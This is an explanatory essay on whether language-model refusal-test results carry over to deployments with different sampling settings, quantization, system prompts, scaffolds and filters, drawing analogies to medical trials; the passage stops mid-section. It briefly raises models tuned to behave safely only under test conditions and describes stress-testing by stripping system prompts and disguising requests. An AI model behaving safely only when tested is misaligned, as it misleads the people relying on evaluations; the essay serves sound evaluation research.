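# External validity of model safety tests when deployment settings differ from test settings

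## Background: what a safety test holds fixed

A safety test of a language model measures how often the model gives replies that the tester has defined as unsafe, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and regulators and customers rely on the results. But every test is run under particular conditions, and people then use the model under different ones. External validity is the degree to which a study's results hold under conditions other than those of the study.

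Suppose a developer wants to know how reliably its new model refuses dangerous requests. It tests the model at 16-bit precision and temperature 0, with a system prompt its staff wrote, and finds almost no failures. It then releases the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Someone downloads a copy that a third party has compressed to 4 bits per number and runs it on a home computer at temperature 1, with no system prompt. This copy has the same name as the model the developer tested, but nobody has measured how often it refuses dangerous requests.

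In the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for a model whose weights anyone can download. The company tested the model without safety filters, and the card's safety section gives no temperature, precision or system prompt for those tests. Elsewhere, the card recommends running the model at temperature 1. Google estimates that the model needs about 69.9 GB of memory at 16 bits and about 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, offers it as a download of 19 to 20 GB, which is far too small for a 16-bit copy. This standard download is probably a 4-bit copy, since a 20 GB version that the packager odytrice published as *Gemma 4 31B* is labeled 4-bit.

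### How a reply comes about

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The sampling settings (temperature, top-p, top-k and random seed) control how each token is drawn.

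The software divides each token's score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. With only two candidates, their odds are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a user has made a dangerous request, and the next token will begin either a refusal or a helpful answer, with odds of 16 to 1 for the refusal at temperature 1. The probability of the helpful answer is then about 6%. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 256 to 1 and that probability falls to 0.4%. At temperature 2 the odds become 4 to 1 and it rises to 20%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the model refuses every time.

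Before the draw, top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Google DeepMind recommends a top-p of 0.95 for Gemma 4. In the example at temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 94%, just below that threshold, so the helpful token stays in. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives a default of 0.9. Under that default, the refusal token reaches the threshold by itself, so the model always refuses. Top-k works in a similar way but keeps a fixed number of tokens. Setting the random seed makes a draw repeatable.

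The model also reads more text than the user typed. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer, operator or user places before the user's messages. A chat template then joins the system prompt and messages into a single string, with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. These pieces can interact. In Gemma 4, for example, a marker at the start of the system prompt switches on step-by-step reasoning, so deleting the whole system prompt may also switch off the reasoning unless the software puts the marker back.

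Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Four bits can represent only 16 distinct values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so a 4-bit copy is heavily rounded. Google warns that lower precision reduces capability somewhat, and offers versions of Gemma 4 that it trained to compensate for the rounding. Experiments on quantized copies examine whether rounding also makes models refuse less often.

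Two further layers sit outside the model. A scaffold is software that adds steps around the model, such as tool calls, critiques or splitting a task into parts. External filters are separate programs that block some requests before they reach the model, or some replies before they reach the user. A test that calls the model directly, with no scaffold and a fixed answer format, still measures behaviour in one particular context. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) raises the possibility that developers optimise their models to behave safely in exactly that context, which would make the safe behaviour weaker elsewhere.

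A model's configuration is everything that determines its replies apart from the user's messages. It consists of the weights and their precision, the sampling settings, the system prompt, the chat template, the scaffold and the filters.

### A safety test, step by step

The tester starts with a list of prompts. AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, has 520. The tester then fixes a configuration, sends each prompt to the model one or more times, and stores the replies. A judge labels every reply as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Finally, the tester divides the number of unsafe replies by the total to get a failure rate for that specific set of prompts, configuration, and judge. For example, 13 unsafe replies out of 520 give a failure rate of 2.5%.

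Much of running a safety test is mechanical, but there is no settled way to do it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency in early 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Even the final scoring steps can distort a result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that judges with a random element and brittle matching rules can give clear behaviour a misleading score.

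In the opening case, one organisation makes every choice in the test. After release, the same choices are divided among the developer, who trains the model; the operator, who builds a product on it; the host, who runs it on some machine; and the user.

| What the test fixes | In the developer's test | Who sets it in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A fixed list | Users, plus any documents or tools the model reads from |
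| Weights and precision | The original at 16 bits | The host, or whoever packaged the download |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | The operator; on a home computer, the packager or the user |
| System prompt | The developer's own | The operator; on a home computer, the packager or the user |
| Chat template | The developer's own | The host's software |
| Scaffold | None | The operator |
| External filters | None | The host or operator; often nobody on a home computer |
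| Judge | A rule, a person or a model | Nobody, as a rule: most replies go unscored |

On a home computer, one person is host, operator and user at once, and may never have made any of these choices deliberately. A user who changes nothing runs the model on defaults that someone else chose, and these vary. Ollama's own copy, *gemma4:31b*, comes with the settings Google DeepMind recommends: temperature 1, top-k 64 and top-p 0.95. BatiAI, a packager, distributes a smaller 4-bit model, *Gemma 4 E2B*, with temperature 0.7 and its own one-line system prompt. The engine llama.cpp, which many local programs use, defaults to a temperature of 0.8, according to Docker's *Configuration options*.

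Researchers often have good reasons to test models under conditions that few users share. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), which is not a safety test, studied how a small Gemma 4 model uses the documents in its prompt. It ran the model at 32-bit precision with no random sampling, which makes the results easy to reproduce. The paper also warns against applying the results to real document-search systems until someone has replicated them there.

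A difference in settings can also make the deployment safer than the test. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters, so if a host adds good filters, fewer unsafe replies could well reach users than the test would suggest.

### Four kinds of validity

The vocabulary for this problem comes from experiments on people. Donald Campbell's first list, in 1957, had eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity, and by 2002 the total had grown to 37, according to The Incidental Economist's *Methods*. In the standard textbook that contains the 2002 list, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) treat external validity as the question of whether a causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments or outcome measures vary. They observe that most experiments are highly local. Researchers try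 one version of a treatment in one place at one time, and readers want to know whether the result holds somewhere else, which may be just as specific as the original setting. For example, readers may need to apply a result about preschool children in Memphis to children in Dallas, or a result about a 16-bit copy of a model to a 4-bit copy.

One of their examples applies fairly well to language models. In the late 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even when they used samples shipped from Folkman's laboratory. They succeeded only after travelling to Boston to learn how to make, store, handle and inject the drug. Its effect depended on other conditions, and the original team did not fully know which ones mattered.

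Internal validity concerns whether the thing the experimenter varied caused the difference in results. If a developer compares a model before and after safety training but also rewrites the system prompt in between, either change could have caused a drop in failures. Construct validity is the match between what the tester counts and the concept the tester wants to measure. A judge that marks every reply without the words "I can't" as unsafe measures phrasing, so it counts a refusal in other words as a failure.

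Statistical precision, part of what textbooks call statistical conclusion validity, depends largely on the number of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 prompts.

A test can do well on all of these and still mislead. Suppose a developer gives its model the same 3,000 harmful requests before and after safety training and changes nothing else. Experts read every reply and agree on which ones are unsafe. Before training, 12% of replies are unsafe, and afterwards none are. The comparison isolates the effect of the training, the labels match what people mean by unsafe, and finding no unsafe replies to 3,000 requests would be unlikely if the true rate were above 0.1%.

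But the developer ran everything at temperature 0. Suppose that for 500 of the requests the trained model has the odds described earlier, 16 to 1 in favour of refusing, and that the first token determines whether it refuses. Suppose also that it refuses the other 2,500 under any sampling settings. At temperature 0 it refuses all 3,000, however often the developer repeats the test. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, it complies with about 29 requests in each pass, a failure rate of about 1%. That is ten times the upper limit that the developer had good statistical grounds to announce. Testing more prompts of the same kind at temperature 0 would have lowered that limit, but it still would not have applied at the other settings. These figures are made up to show the mechanism, and the size of the effect in real models has to be measured.

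Whether a problem affects internal or external validity can depend on what the tester claims. Kirgis and colleagues use internal validity in a slightly different sense, to mean whether a score reflects the capability the test is supposed to measure. Their example is an AI agent whose token budget runs out too early. If the tester claims to measure the agent's general skill at cyberattacks, the small budget makes the measurement itself invalid. If the tester claims only to measure this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is valid, and the problem arises only when someone applies it to a larger budget. Similarly, the 3,000-prompt result is correct for the model at temperature 0 but wrong when stated as a result about the model in general.

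External validity can be tested, and results sometimes carry over to new settings. The textbook section *4.4.1 Validity*, from *Bit by Bit*, describes a study of 300 Californian homes in which information about neighbours' electricity use led households to use less. The company Opower then ran a version of the treatment in 111 experiments on about 8.5 million households. Consumption fell again on average, but by less at the sites that joined later, perhaps because the early sites had more environmentally minded customers. The direction of the effect therefore carried over better than its size. In safety testing, a company choosing between two models may need to know only which one fails less often, but a claim that a model fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests requires the failure rate itself to carry over.

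### What licenses a claim about another configuration?

A failure rate describes a model in a specific configuration on a specific set of prompts. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, since changing how replies are elicited, scored or sampled changes the number while the model stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials with human participants, similarly advises readers to treat a single study as "informative about a specific configuration". A claim about a different configuration therefore needs further justification.

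There are too many possible configurations to test them all. Ollama lists 51 variants of Gemma 4, and trying each with five temperatures and ten system prompts would make 2,550 configurations, without counting scaffolds. User prompts are even harder to specify, because what a user types next depends on the last reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a tester can write down a probability distribution over inputs without any evidence that future conversations will follow it. The tester also has to say which users or which kind of interaction the test represents, and why that suits the intended use.

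A more modest approach is to vary the setup and check whether the result holds. In its checklist for judging AI evaluations, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates external validity as reasonable when, among other things, test conditions approximate realistic deployment and results are robust to changes in setup. The tester must still decide which changes to try and how strongly results at, for example, three sampling temperatures support a conclusion about a fourth.

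Applying a measured failure rate to an untested configuration assumes that the differences between the tested and untested configurations do not affect the rate, or that they change it by a known amount. This assumption is trivial when a host only renames the model file. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 changes nearly all of them, so the assumption then needs evidence.

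## Explanatory and pragmatic trials, and how safety tests compare

Long before anyone tested a language model, medical researchers found that a treatment that does well in a trial may do worse when ordinary doctors give it to ordinary patients. In 1967 two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, argued that this happened partly because trial designers had not decided what they wanted to know. Zwarenstein (2016), in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, recounts their distinction between explanatory trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works, and pragmatic trials, which help people choose between treatments. Schwartz and Lellouch thought that most researchers had taken the explanatory approach "without question", often when a pragmatic trial would have been easier to justify.

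Their example was an imaginary cancer drug that makes tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy, but only if patients take it for 30 days first. To learn whether the drug sensitises tumours, researchers should start everyone's radiotherapy on day 31, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. To learn which treatment a doctor should choose, they should start radiotherapy immediately in the group without the drug, because no doctor would make those patients wait a month for no benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 patients survive after immediate radiotherapy, 50 after delayed radiotherapy, and 55 after the drug followed by delayed radiotherapy. The explanatory trial would correctly show that adding the drug to delayed radiotherapy saves five more patients per 100, and the pragmatic trial would correctly show that five fewer survive with the drug than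 with immediate radiotherapy.

The rest of the design follows from the purpose. In an explanatory trial, researchers tend to pick patients who are likely to respond, give the highest safe dose, check that everyone takes it, and measure something close to the supposed mechanism, such as a substance in the blood. These choices make an effect easier to detect. They also make a negative result more informative, since skipped doses cannot explain it. In a pragmatic trial, researchers admit anyone who would get the treatment in ordinary care, let doctors work as they normally do, and count outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths.

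Two trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, show how far explanatory and pragmatic designs can differ. Both were reported in 1986 and gave heart attack patients the same dose. ISAM, the more explanatory trial, enrolled 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals. It excluded people over 75 and people who arrived more than six hours after the attack, and it used a placebo so that neither patients nor doctors knew who had received the drug. A blood measure of heart damage improved, but ISAM found no statistically significant difference in deaths after 21 days. GISSI enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 Italian coronary care units, more than 90% of the country's total, and apart from giving the drug, each hospital treated patients as usual. Of the patients who received streptokinase, 10.7% died within 21 days, compared with 13% of the others.

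Sample size probably explains much of why the drug failed in the more controlled trial and passed in routine care. The more controlled trial had about 850 patients in each group, so the difference between two death rates near 12% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A trial of that size would miss a true difference of 2.3 points about two times in three. GISSI could be large because its investigators collected so little data on each patient.

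The purpose of a trial can even change its statistical design. If someone has to pick one of two treatments and both work equally well, either choice is fine, so the only mistake that matters is picking the worse one when they differ. Schwartz and Lellouch calculated that a trial designed only to keep that mistake rare needs fewer than half as many patients. According to Zwarenstein, trial designers never took up the idea. It would suit a company choosing between two models at the same price that wants only to avoid the less safe one.

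### Vetted surgeons

A clear medical example of a safety figure from a trial that did not hold in ordinary practice comes from surgery on the carotid arteries, which carry blood through the neck to the brain. Fatty deposits can narrow these arteries and cause a stroke. A surgeon can open the artery and remove the deposit, but the operation sometimes causes a stroke or kills the patient. For people without symptoms, surgery is worthwhile only if it prevents more strokes than it causes.

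In a large trial called ACAS, surgery lowered such patients' five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, examined how the trial selected its surgeons. The organisers accepted only surgeons with good safety records, initially rejecting 40% of applicants, and later barred those whose patients had bad outcomes during the trial. One patient in 724 (0.14%) died from the operation. Across 46 sets of surgical results that other teams published between 1990 and 2000, the death rate was 1.11%, eight times as high. The risk of stroke or death was 1.50% in ACAS and 4.30% in the eight published series where a neurologist had assessed the patients, as in the trial.

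If surgery prevents as many later strokes in an ordinary hospital as it did in ACAS, and only the risk of the operation differs, the extra 2.8 percentage points of risk would cut the benefit from 5 points to about 2.2. That would remove more than half of the benefit, even though the trial's randomization and arithmetic were sound. Rothwell adds that the surgeons ACAS rejected probably kept operating.

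A developer that tests its own model resembles the ACAS organisers. Its engineers know the model's correct chat template and which system prompt works best, and they run the model at full precision. People who later run a compressed copy at home are more like the surgeons who were not admitted to the trial.

Treatment delay can differ between settings, as well as skill. In a European trial of the same operation, for patients who had recently had symptoms, the typical delay between the last symptoms and entry into the trial was more than two months in the United Kingdom and three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Among patients with severe narrowing, surgery cut the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side by 19.9 percentage points at the fast centres and 7.6 points at the slow ones. Delay is an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size or direction of the measured effect.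 Rothwell notes that none of the trial's publications mentioned the national differences, so a doctor who read them could not have known how heavily the benefit depended on speed.

### Nine design choices

Most trials mix explanatory and pragmatic features. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) helps trial designers describe the mixture by dividing a trial's design into nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). A high score does not mean a better trial. Designers first decide what the trial is for, then score their plans and revise any choice that does not fit that purpose.

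Applying PRECIS-2 to a refusal test requires matching the parts of a trial to parts of the test. Prompts correspond to patients, the model's safety training to the treatment, and hosts and operators to hospitals and their staff. The comparison group has no obvious counterpart. PRECIS-2 assumes a trial with two groups, one of which gets usual care, but a refusal test often measures a single model. When it does, the PRECIS-2 scores can describe only how closely the test resembles actual use.

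**Eligibility** concerns how closely the people in a trial resemble those who would get the treatment in ordinary care. In a model test, it concerns which prompts the tester includes. Trials often exclude most candidates. Rothwell cites a review of 41 trials by the US National Institutes of Health in which the average exclusion rate was 73%. A refusal test excludes far more, leaving out nearly everything people ask a chatbot. This is sensible if the tester wants to know how the model handles dangerous requests, but a 2.5% failure rate on the test does not imply that 2.5% of all replies in deployment are unsafe.

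**Recruitment** concerns how those participants enter the trial. Testers can write prompts themselves, pay specialists to write them, or draw them from conversations that users have agreed to share. Selection at this stage can change a result substantially. In one trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, researchers first gave it to 632 patients and then ran the main comparison on only the 215 who had improved. A benchmark builder who keeps only the prompts that last year's models failed makes a similar selection, and the failure rate will probably be higher than on the original pool.

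**Setting** is where the trial takes place. For a model, this is the serving software and the numerical precision of the weights. Like the delay in the European surgery trial, these may affect the result without appearing in the published report.

**Organisation** covers the expertise and resources used to deliver the treatment, such as the ACAS surgeons. In a model test, the counterparts are external filters and any staff who review flagged conversations or set up the system.

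**Flexibility of delivery** is the freedom doctors have in giving the treatment. The counterpart in a safety test is the range of sampling settings and system prompts it covers. The GISSI investigators left most of the patients' care to each hospital. A tester could do the same by letting a sample of operators configure the model themselves.

**Flexibility of adherence** concerns what researchers do to keep participants on the treatment. Rothwell reports that one trial of salts and blood pressure began with a placebo period to find patients who did not take their pills reliably, and excluded 93% of candidates. For models, adherence means that operators keep the settings the developer recommends. A test script runs as written, so adherence is perfect unless a tester deliberately studies non-adherence.

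**Follow-up** needs some adjustment when applied to safety tests. Loudon and colleagues treat a trial as more explanatory if researchers examine patients more often than ordinary doctors would. Refusal tests tend to differ from deployment by having less follow-up, because they stop after one reply and take place before release. Medical trials can also have too little follow-up. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) gives the example of schizophrenia. The illness can last for decades, but only 20% of the trials followed patients for longer than six months.

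**Primary outcome** concerns whether the main measurement matters to the participants. A refusal label is, in medical terms, a surrogate outcome, an indirect sign of what researchers care about. An unsafe reply may not lead to actual harm, such as a poisoning or a hacked account. Rothwell warns that surrogates have often misled doctors, and that some treatments improved the surrogate but turned out to be useless or harmful. Home-made scales can also mislead. A review of 2,000 schizophrenia trials counted 640 different scales, many of which researchers had devised for a single trial, and these untested scales were more likely than established ones to show a significant effect. Safety testers who write their own instructions for a judge are similarly free to devise their own measure.

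**Primary analysis** concerns whether the researchers count everyone. Zwarenstein describes a trial of the heart drug Anturane whose investigators left out some patients. When a statistician put them back at the request of the US drug regulator, the result was no longer statistically significant. The equivalent in a model test is leaving out replies that time out, come back empty or confuse the judge.

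### Scoring a refusal test

In the example run from the Background, the model gave 13 unsafe replies to AdvBench's 520 requests, a failure rate of 2.5%. Suppose the developer ran it as in the opening case, at 16 bits and temperature 0 with its own system prompt, and the target deployment is the 4-bit home copy at temperature 1 with no system prompt.

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2 | The list covers dangerous requests, but each one is short and open, with no disguise, attached document or earlier conversation |
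| Recruitment | 1 | Researchers compiled the list; home users did not send these requests |
| Setting | 1 | The developer runs the 16-bit original on its own servers |
| Organisation | 4 | Neither the test nor the home computer has filters or reviewers, but the developer's engineers know the model better |
| Flexibility (delivery) | 1 | The test covers one temperature and one system prompt |
| Flexibility (adherence) | 1 | The script enforces every setting; at home nobody does |
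| Follow-up | 1 | The test ends after one reply and takes place before release |
| Primary outcome | 2 | The judge labels text and does not check whether the instructions work or whether anyone uses them |
| Primary analysis | 5 | All 520 replies count |

The last score depends on how the tester counts empty replies. If 20 of the 520 replies had come back empty and the tester had dropped them, the failure rate would be 13 out of 500, or 2.6%, which looks harmless. But if all 20 requests would have produced unsafe replies on a second try, the true rate is 33 out of 520, or 6.3%.

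Most of the scores would change if the same test were judged against a different target. If the developer wanted to know about its own chat service, and that service ran the same 16-bit weights with the same system prompt, the setting score would rise to 5. The organisation score would fall if the service had filters that the test left out.

Averaging the nine scores would be a mistake. The average here is 2, but complete counting does not make up for testing a different copy of the model. The individual scores are also fairly rough. In the tool's development, 19 raters scored 15 trial plans, and Loudon and colleagues took the results as support for it. Neta and Johnson (2018), in *Informing real-world practice with real-world evidence*, scored five trials with a team that had trained together and had detailed information, but the raters still disagreed widely, partly because they had different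 ideas of what usual care was. Neta and Johnson conclude that the tool works better as a basis for discussion than as an absolute measure. Developers may also score their own safety tests generously. In one study of the original PRECIS that Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2013) describe in *Making clinical trials more relevant*, researchers rated their own trials as more pragmatic than independent raters did, although they may simply have known more about them.

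### A model that did well alone

The refusal test in the table leaves out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what can happen when a test includes users. They studied medical advice rather than refusals, but they tested the same models with and without users, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, working from the finished scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.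 The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

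The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three. Accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points because the models were reading what users typed instead of the doctors' full descriptions, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also had to choose among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

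Even the ranking of the models may not have carried over. Command R+ had the lowest score on conditions when it worked alone, 90.8%, and the highest in conversation, 73.2%. The margins of error for the conversation scores overlap, so the change in ranking could be due to chance, but a hospital that had picked a chatbot based on how the models scored alone would have had little reason to trust its choice.

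Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, and in several cases scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far too little, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results for a given scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose an action, and did not predict how well people identified conditions.

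The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill or frightened, which could have made them more or less careful. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A model that asked better questions might recover some of the first loss. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with users. Their figures give a reason for doubt, because the models working alone were already close to the maximum score at identifying conditions, so most of the room for improvement was in the conversation.

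### Which way the error runs

In Bean and colleagues' study, favourable conditions made the models look more useful than they were. This kind of error is acceptable, or even desirable, in some tests. In a dangerous-capability test, the tester tries to get a model to complete a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network, to find out whether it can. There is a case for using favourable conditions in such a test, and for distrusting a refusal test run at the developer's default settings.

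1. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability test wants to be able to claim that nobody could use the model to complete the task.
2. This is a claim about the highest success rate that any user could reach with any configuration. It needs an upper bound.
3. If the model fails even with expert prompting, good tools and plenty of time, it will also fail for users who give it less.
4. The tester should therefore make conditions as favourable to success as possible, even if hardly anyone will use the model that way.
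5. A developer that runs a refusal test wants to claim that the model will rarely give unsafe replies after release.
6. The failure rate can differ between configurations, and it may be higher or lower than at the developer's defaults.
7. The developer did not choose its defaults because they were the worst case for refusals.
8. The failure rate at the defaults is therefore a single point. It gives no upper bound on the rate elsewhere, and no lower bound either.

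The reasoning about capabilities resembles the reasoning behind an explanatory drug trial. If a drug does nothing at the highest safe dose in patients who take every pill, a doctor has little reason to expect it to work at half the dose in patients who forget some of their pills.

The third premise is the weak one, because deployers may get more out of a model than the testers did. Testers have a deadline, while people who use the model after release can spend years building better tools for it. If the weights are public, they can also train it further. Leaving aside sampling error, the highest success rate that testers observe is a lower bound on what the model can do. It is also an upper bound for deployment only if no configuration that deployers use has a higher success rate than the best one the testers tried. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes a certain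 attack 40% of the time, and its testers reach 30% with their best scaffold. If someone later writes a scaffold that reaches 45%, the developer's claim that the model is below the danger threshold was false, even though its test was accurate.

This objection defeats the argument in its simple form. A success in the test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that these testers could not get it to. A developer can narrow the gap by giving its testers at least the skill, time and tools of the most capable attacker it worries about, and by treating a result just under the danger level as if it were above it. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because testers know they should try to raise the measured rate, and every improvement in their methods brings it closer to the maximum.

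Refusal testers can also choose conditions that make failures more likely. They can remove the system prompt, use a 4-bit copy of the model, raise the temperature and disguise the requests. The highest failure rate they find is a much better guide to the worst case than the rate at the default settings, though someone may still find a worse configuration. This approach suits a developer who fears a single catastrophic reply. To estimate how many unsafe replies users will receive, a developer needs a more pragmatic design that tests a typical mix of prompts and configurations, for example by replaying real conversations.

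A test at the default settings can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in deployment. The carotid trial suggests that the model will look too safe, as does the possibility, raised in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, that developers tune their models to behave well under test conditions. But Rothwell observes that trials can overstate the risks of a new treatment when researchers try it first on very sick patients. A list of 520 harmful requests is also much harsher than an ordinary day's use, and a host may add filters that the developer's test did not have. Someone who wants to correct a published failure rate needs to know which differences apply and how large their effects are.

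A model's score when tested alone may also not be an upper limit on what people can do with it. It was a safe upper limit for the participants in Bean and colleagues' study, who did much worse than the models did alone. But they were members of the public working outside their expertise. The study did not test skilled attackers who can spot and correct a model's mistakes, and who might do better than the model alone. Researchers can measure this in a randomized trial that gives only some participants access to the model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks.

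### Is the distinction sound?

A 2022 critique in the philosophy journal Synthese concludes that the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials is conceptually problematic and less useful than its supporters think. One of its main objections is that supporters confuse the features of pragmatic trials, such as broad admission and loose supervision, with the trials' goal of finding out how well a treatment works in practice. Some of those features can hinder that goal. The critique also treats a claim that a treatment is effective as a prediction, which must rest on more than the result of one trial. It accepts that trials lie on a continuum with several dimensions, so citing the nine scales of PRECIS-2 does not answer it.

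Schwartz and Lellouch's cancer example supports the charge of confusion. Their explanatory trial delays radiotherapy in both groups only to isolate the effect of the drug, though the delay is not ideal for anyone. Loudon and colleagues, however, define an explanatory trial as one that tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions. Holding conditions constant is different from making them favourable, and testers of models do both. They may set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce the result, which controls the conditions. They may also give an agent better tools, which makes the conditions favourable and, unlike the temperature setting, helps to establish an upper bound on capability.

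Doctors have also found that pragmatic features can spoil a trial. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (Singer and Vincent, 2026) discusses three trials, with nearly 4,000 patients in total, that compared higher and lower blood pressure targets. The investigators let the usual ward staff adjust the drugs. None of the trials came close to its targets, and the two groups' blood pressures clearly separated in only one. Singer and Vincent regard the results as uninterpretable. The trials could not show whether higher blood pressure itself helps, though a defender could answer that they did show what happens when a hospital adopts such a policy, since ordinary staff would miss the targets too.

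The same thing could happen with a safety prompt. Suppose a developer's recommended system prompt lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points wherever operators use it, but 70% of operators delete it. A study of all operators who received the recommendation would find an average drop of only 3 points. That is the right figure for predicting the recommendation's effect, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that the prompt hardly works and to stop supplying it.

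Variety also does not guarantee that a result will apply elsewhere. Rothwell warns that including many different hospitals and patients in a trial can make it very hard to apply the average result to any particular hospital. If a model fails 1% of the time at nine hosts and 41% of the time at a tenth, the average failure rate is 5%, which does not match the rate at any of the ten.

The best reply to the complaint that pragmatic trials do not generalize better is Loudon and colleagues' own definition of pragmatism as "only a close matching" between care in the trial and care in the setting where people will apply the results. On this reading, a pragmatic trial's results need not hold everywhere, and a test at a single specialist hospital can be highly pragmatic if the treatment is meant for specialist hospitals. The refusal test's scores also depend on the target, with the score for setting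 rising from 1 to 5 when the target changes from home computers to the developer's own service.

If the scores measure only matching, however, they cannot show which mismatches matter. A statistician who knows which differences change the failure rate, and has measured their effects, can sometimes use a transport formula from causal inference to calculate the rate in a new setting. The refusal test above scored 1 for setting because home users run a 4-bit copy of the model and the developer tested a 16-bit one. Someone has to run the 520 requests on both copies to find out how that difference affects the 2.5% figure.

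## Which deployments a safety claim is about

Suppose someone runs the 520 requests on both copies and gets a failure rate of 2.5% at 16 bits and a hypothetical 6% at 4 bits. The claim that the model fails on fewer than 3% of these requests would then be true on the developer's servers but false on the home computer. For all users together, the claim could become false without any change to either copy, because the overall rate depends on the share of requests that go to the 4-bit copy. The overall rate is 2.85% if that share is 10%, and 3.2% if it is 20%.

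The claim "the model is safe" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the target deployment, which is the mix of prompts and configurations the claim covers. Mathematically, the target deployment is a joint probability distribution that assigns a probability P(x, c) to each pair of a prompt x and a configuration c. If f(x, c) is the chance of an unsafe reply to x under c, the failure rate in the target deployment is the sum of P(x, c) × f(x, c) over all pairs. A safety test estimates f for the pairs it tries but gives no information about P.

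The distribution has to cover configurations and prompts jointly because people who choose unusual configurations may also send unusual prompts. For example, a model might have 90% of its conversations under the standard system prompt and 10% under one that tells it never to refuse. In the first group, 1% of conversations contain a dangerous request, and the model complies with 2% of these requests. In the second group, 10% contain one, and the model complies with 50%. Overall, 0.52% of conversations end in an unsafe reply. Someone who knew only the averages would multiply the share of dangerous requests (1.9%) by the average compliance rate (6.8%) and get 0.13%, a quarter of the true figure.

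### Three targets for one model

The narrowest safety claim covers only the developer's own product, such as a chat app. The developer chooses the whole configuration and can log what users type, so it can measure P directly.

If a developer also sells access to its model through a programming interface, its safety claim extends to everything that operators build on it. The developer still holds the weights and decides their numerical precision, but operators make most of the other choices. The developer receives what operators send, but it cannot see the filters they run on their own servers or what their software does with the model's replies.

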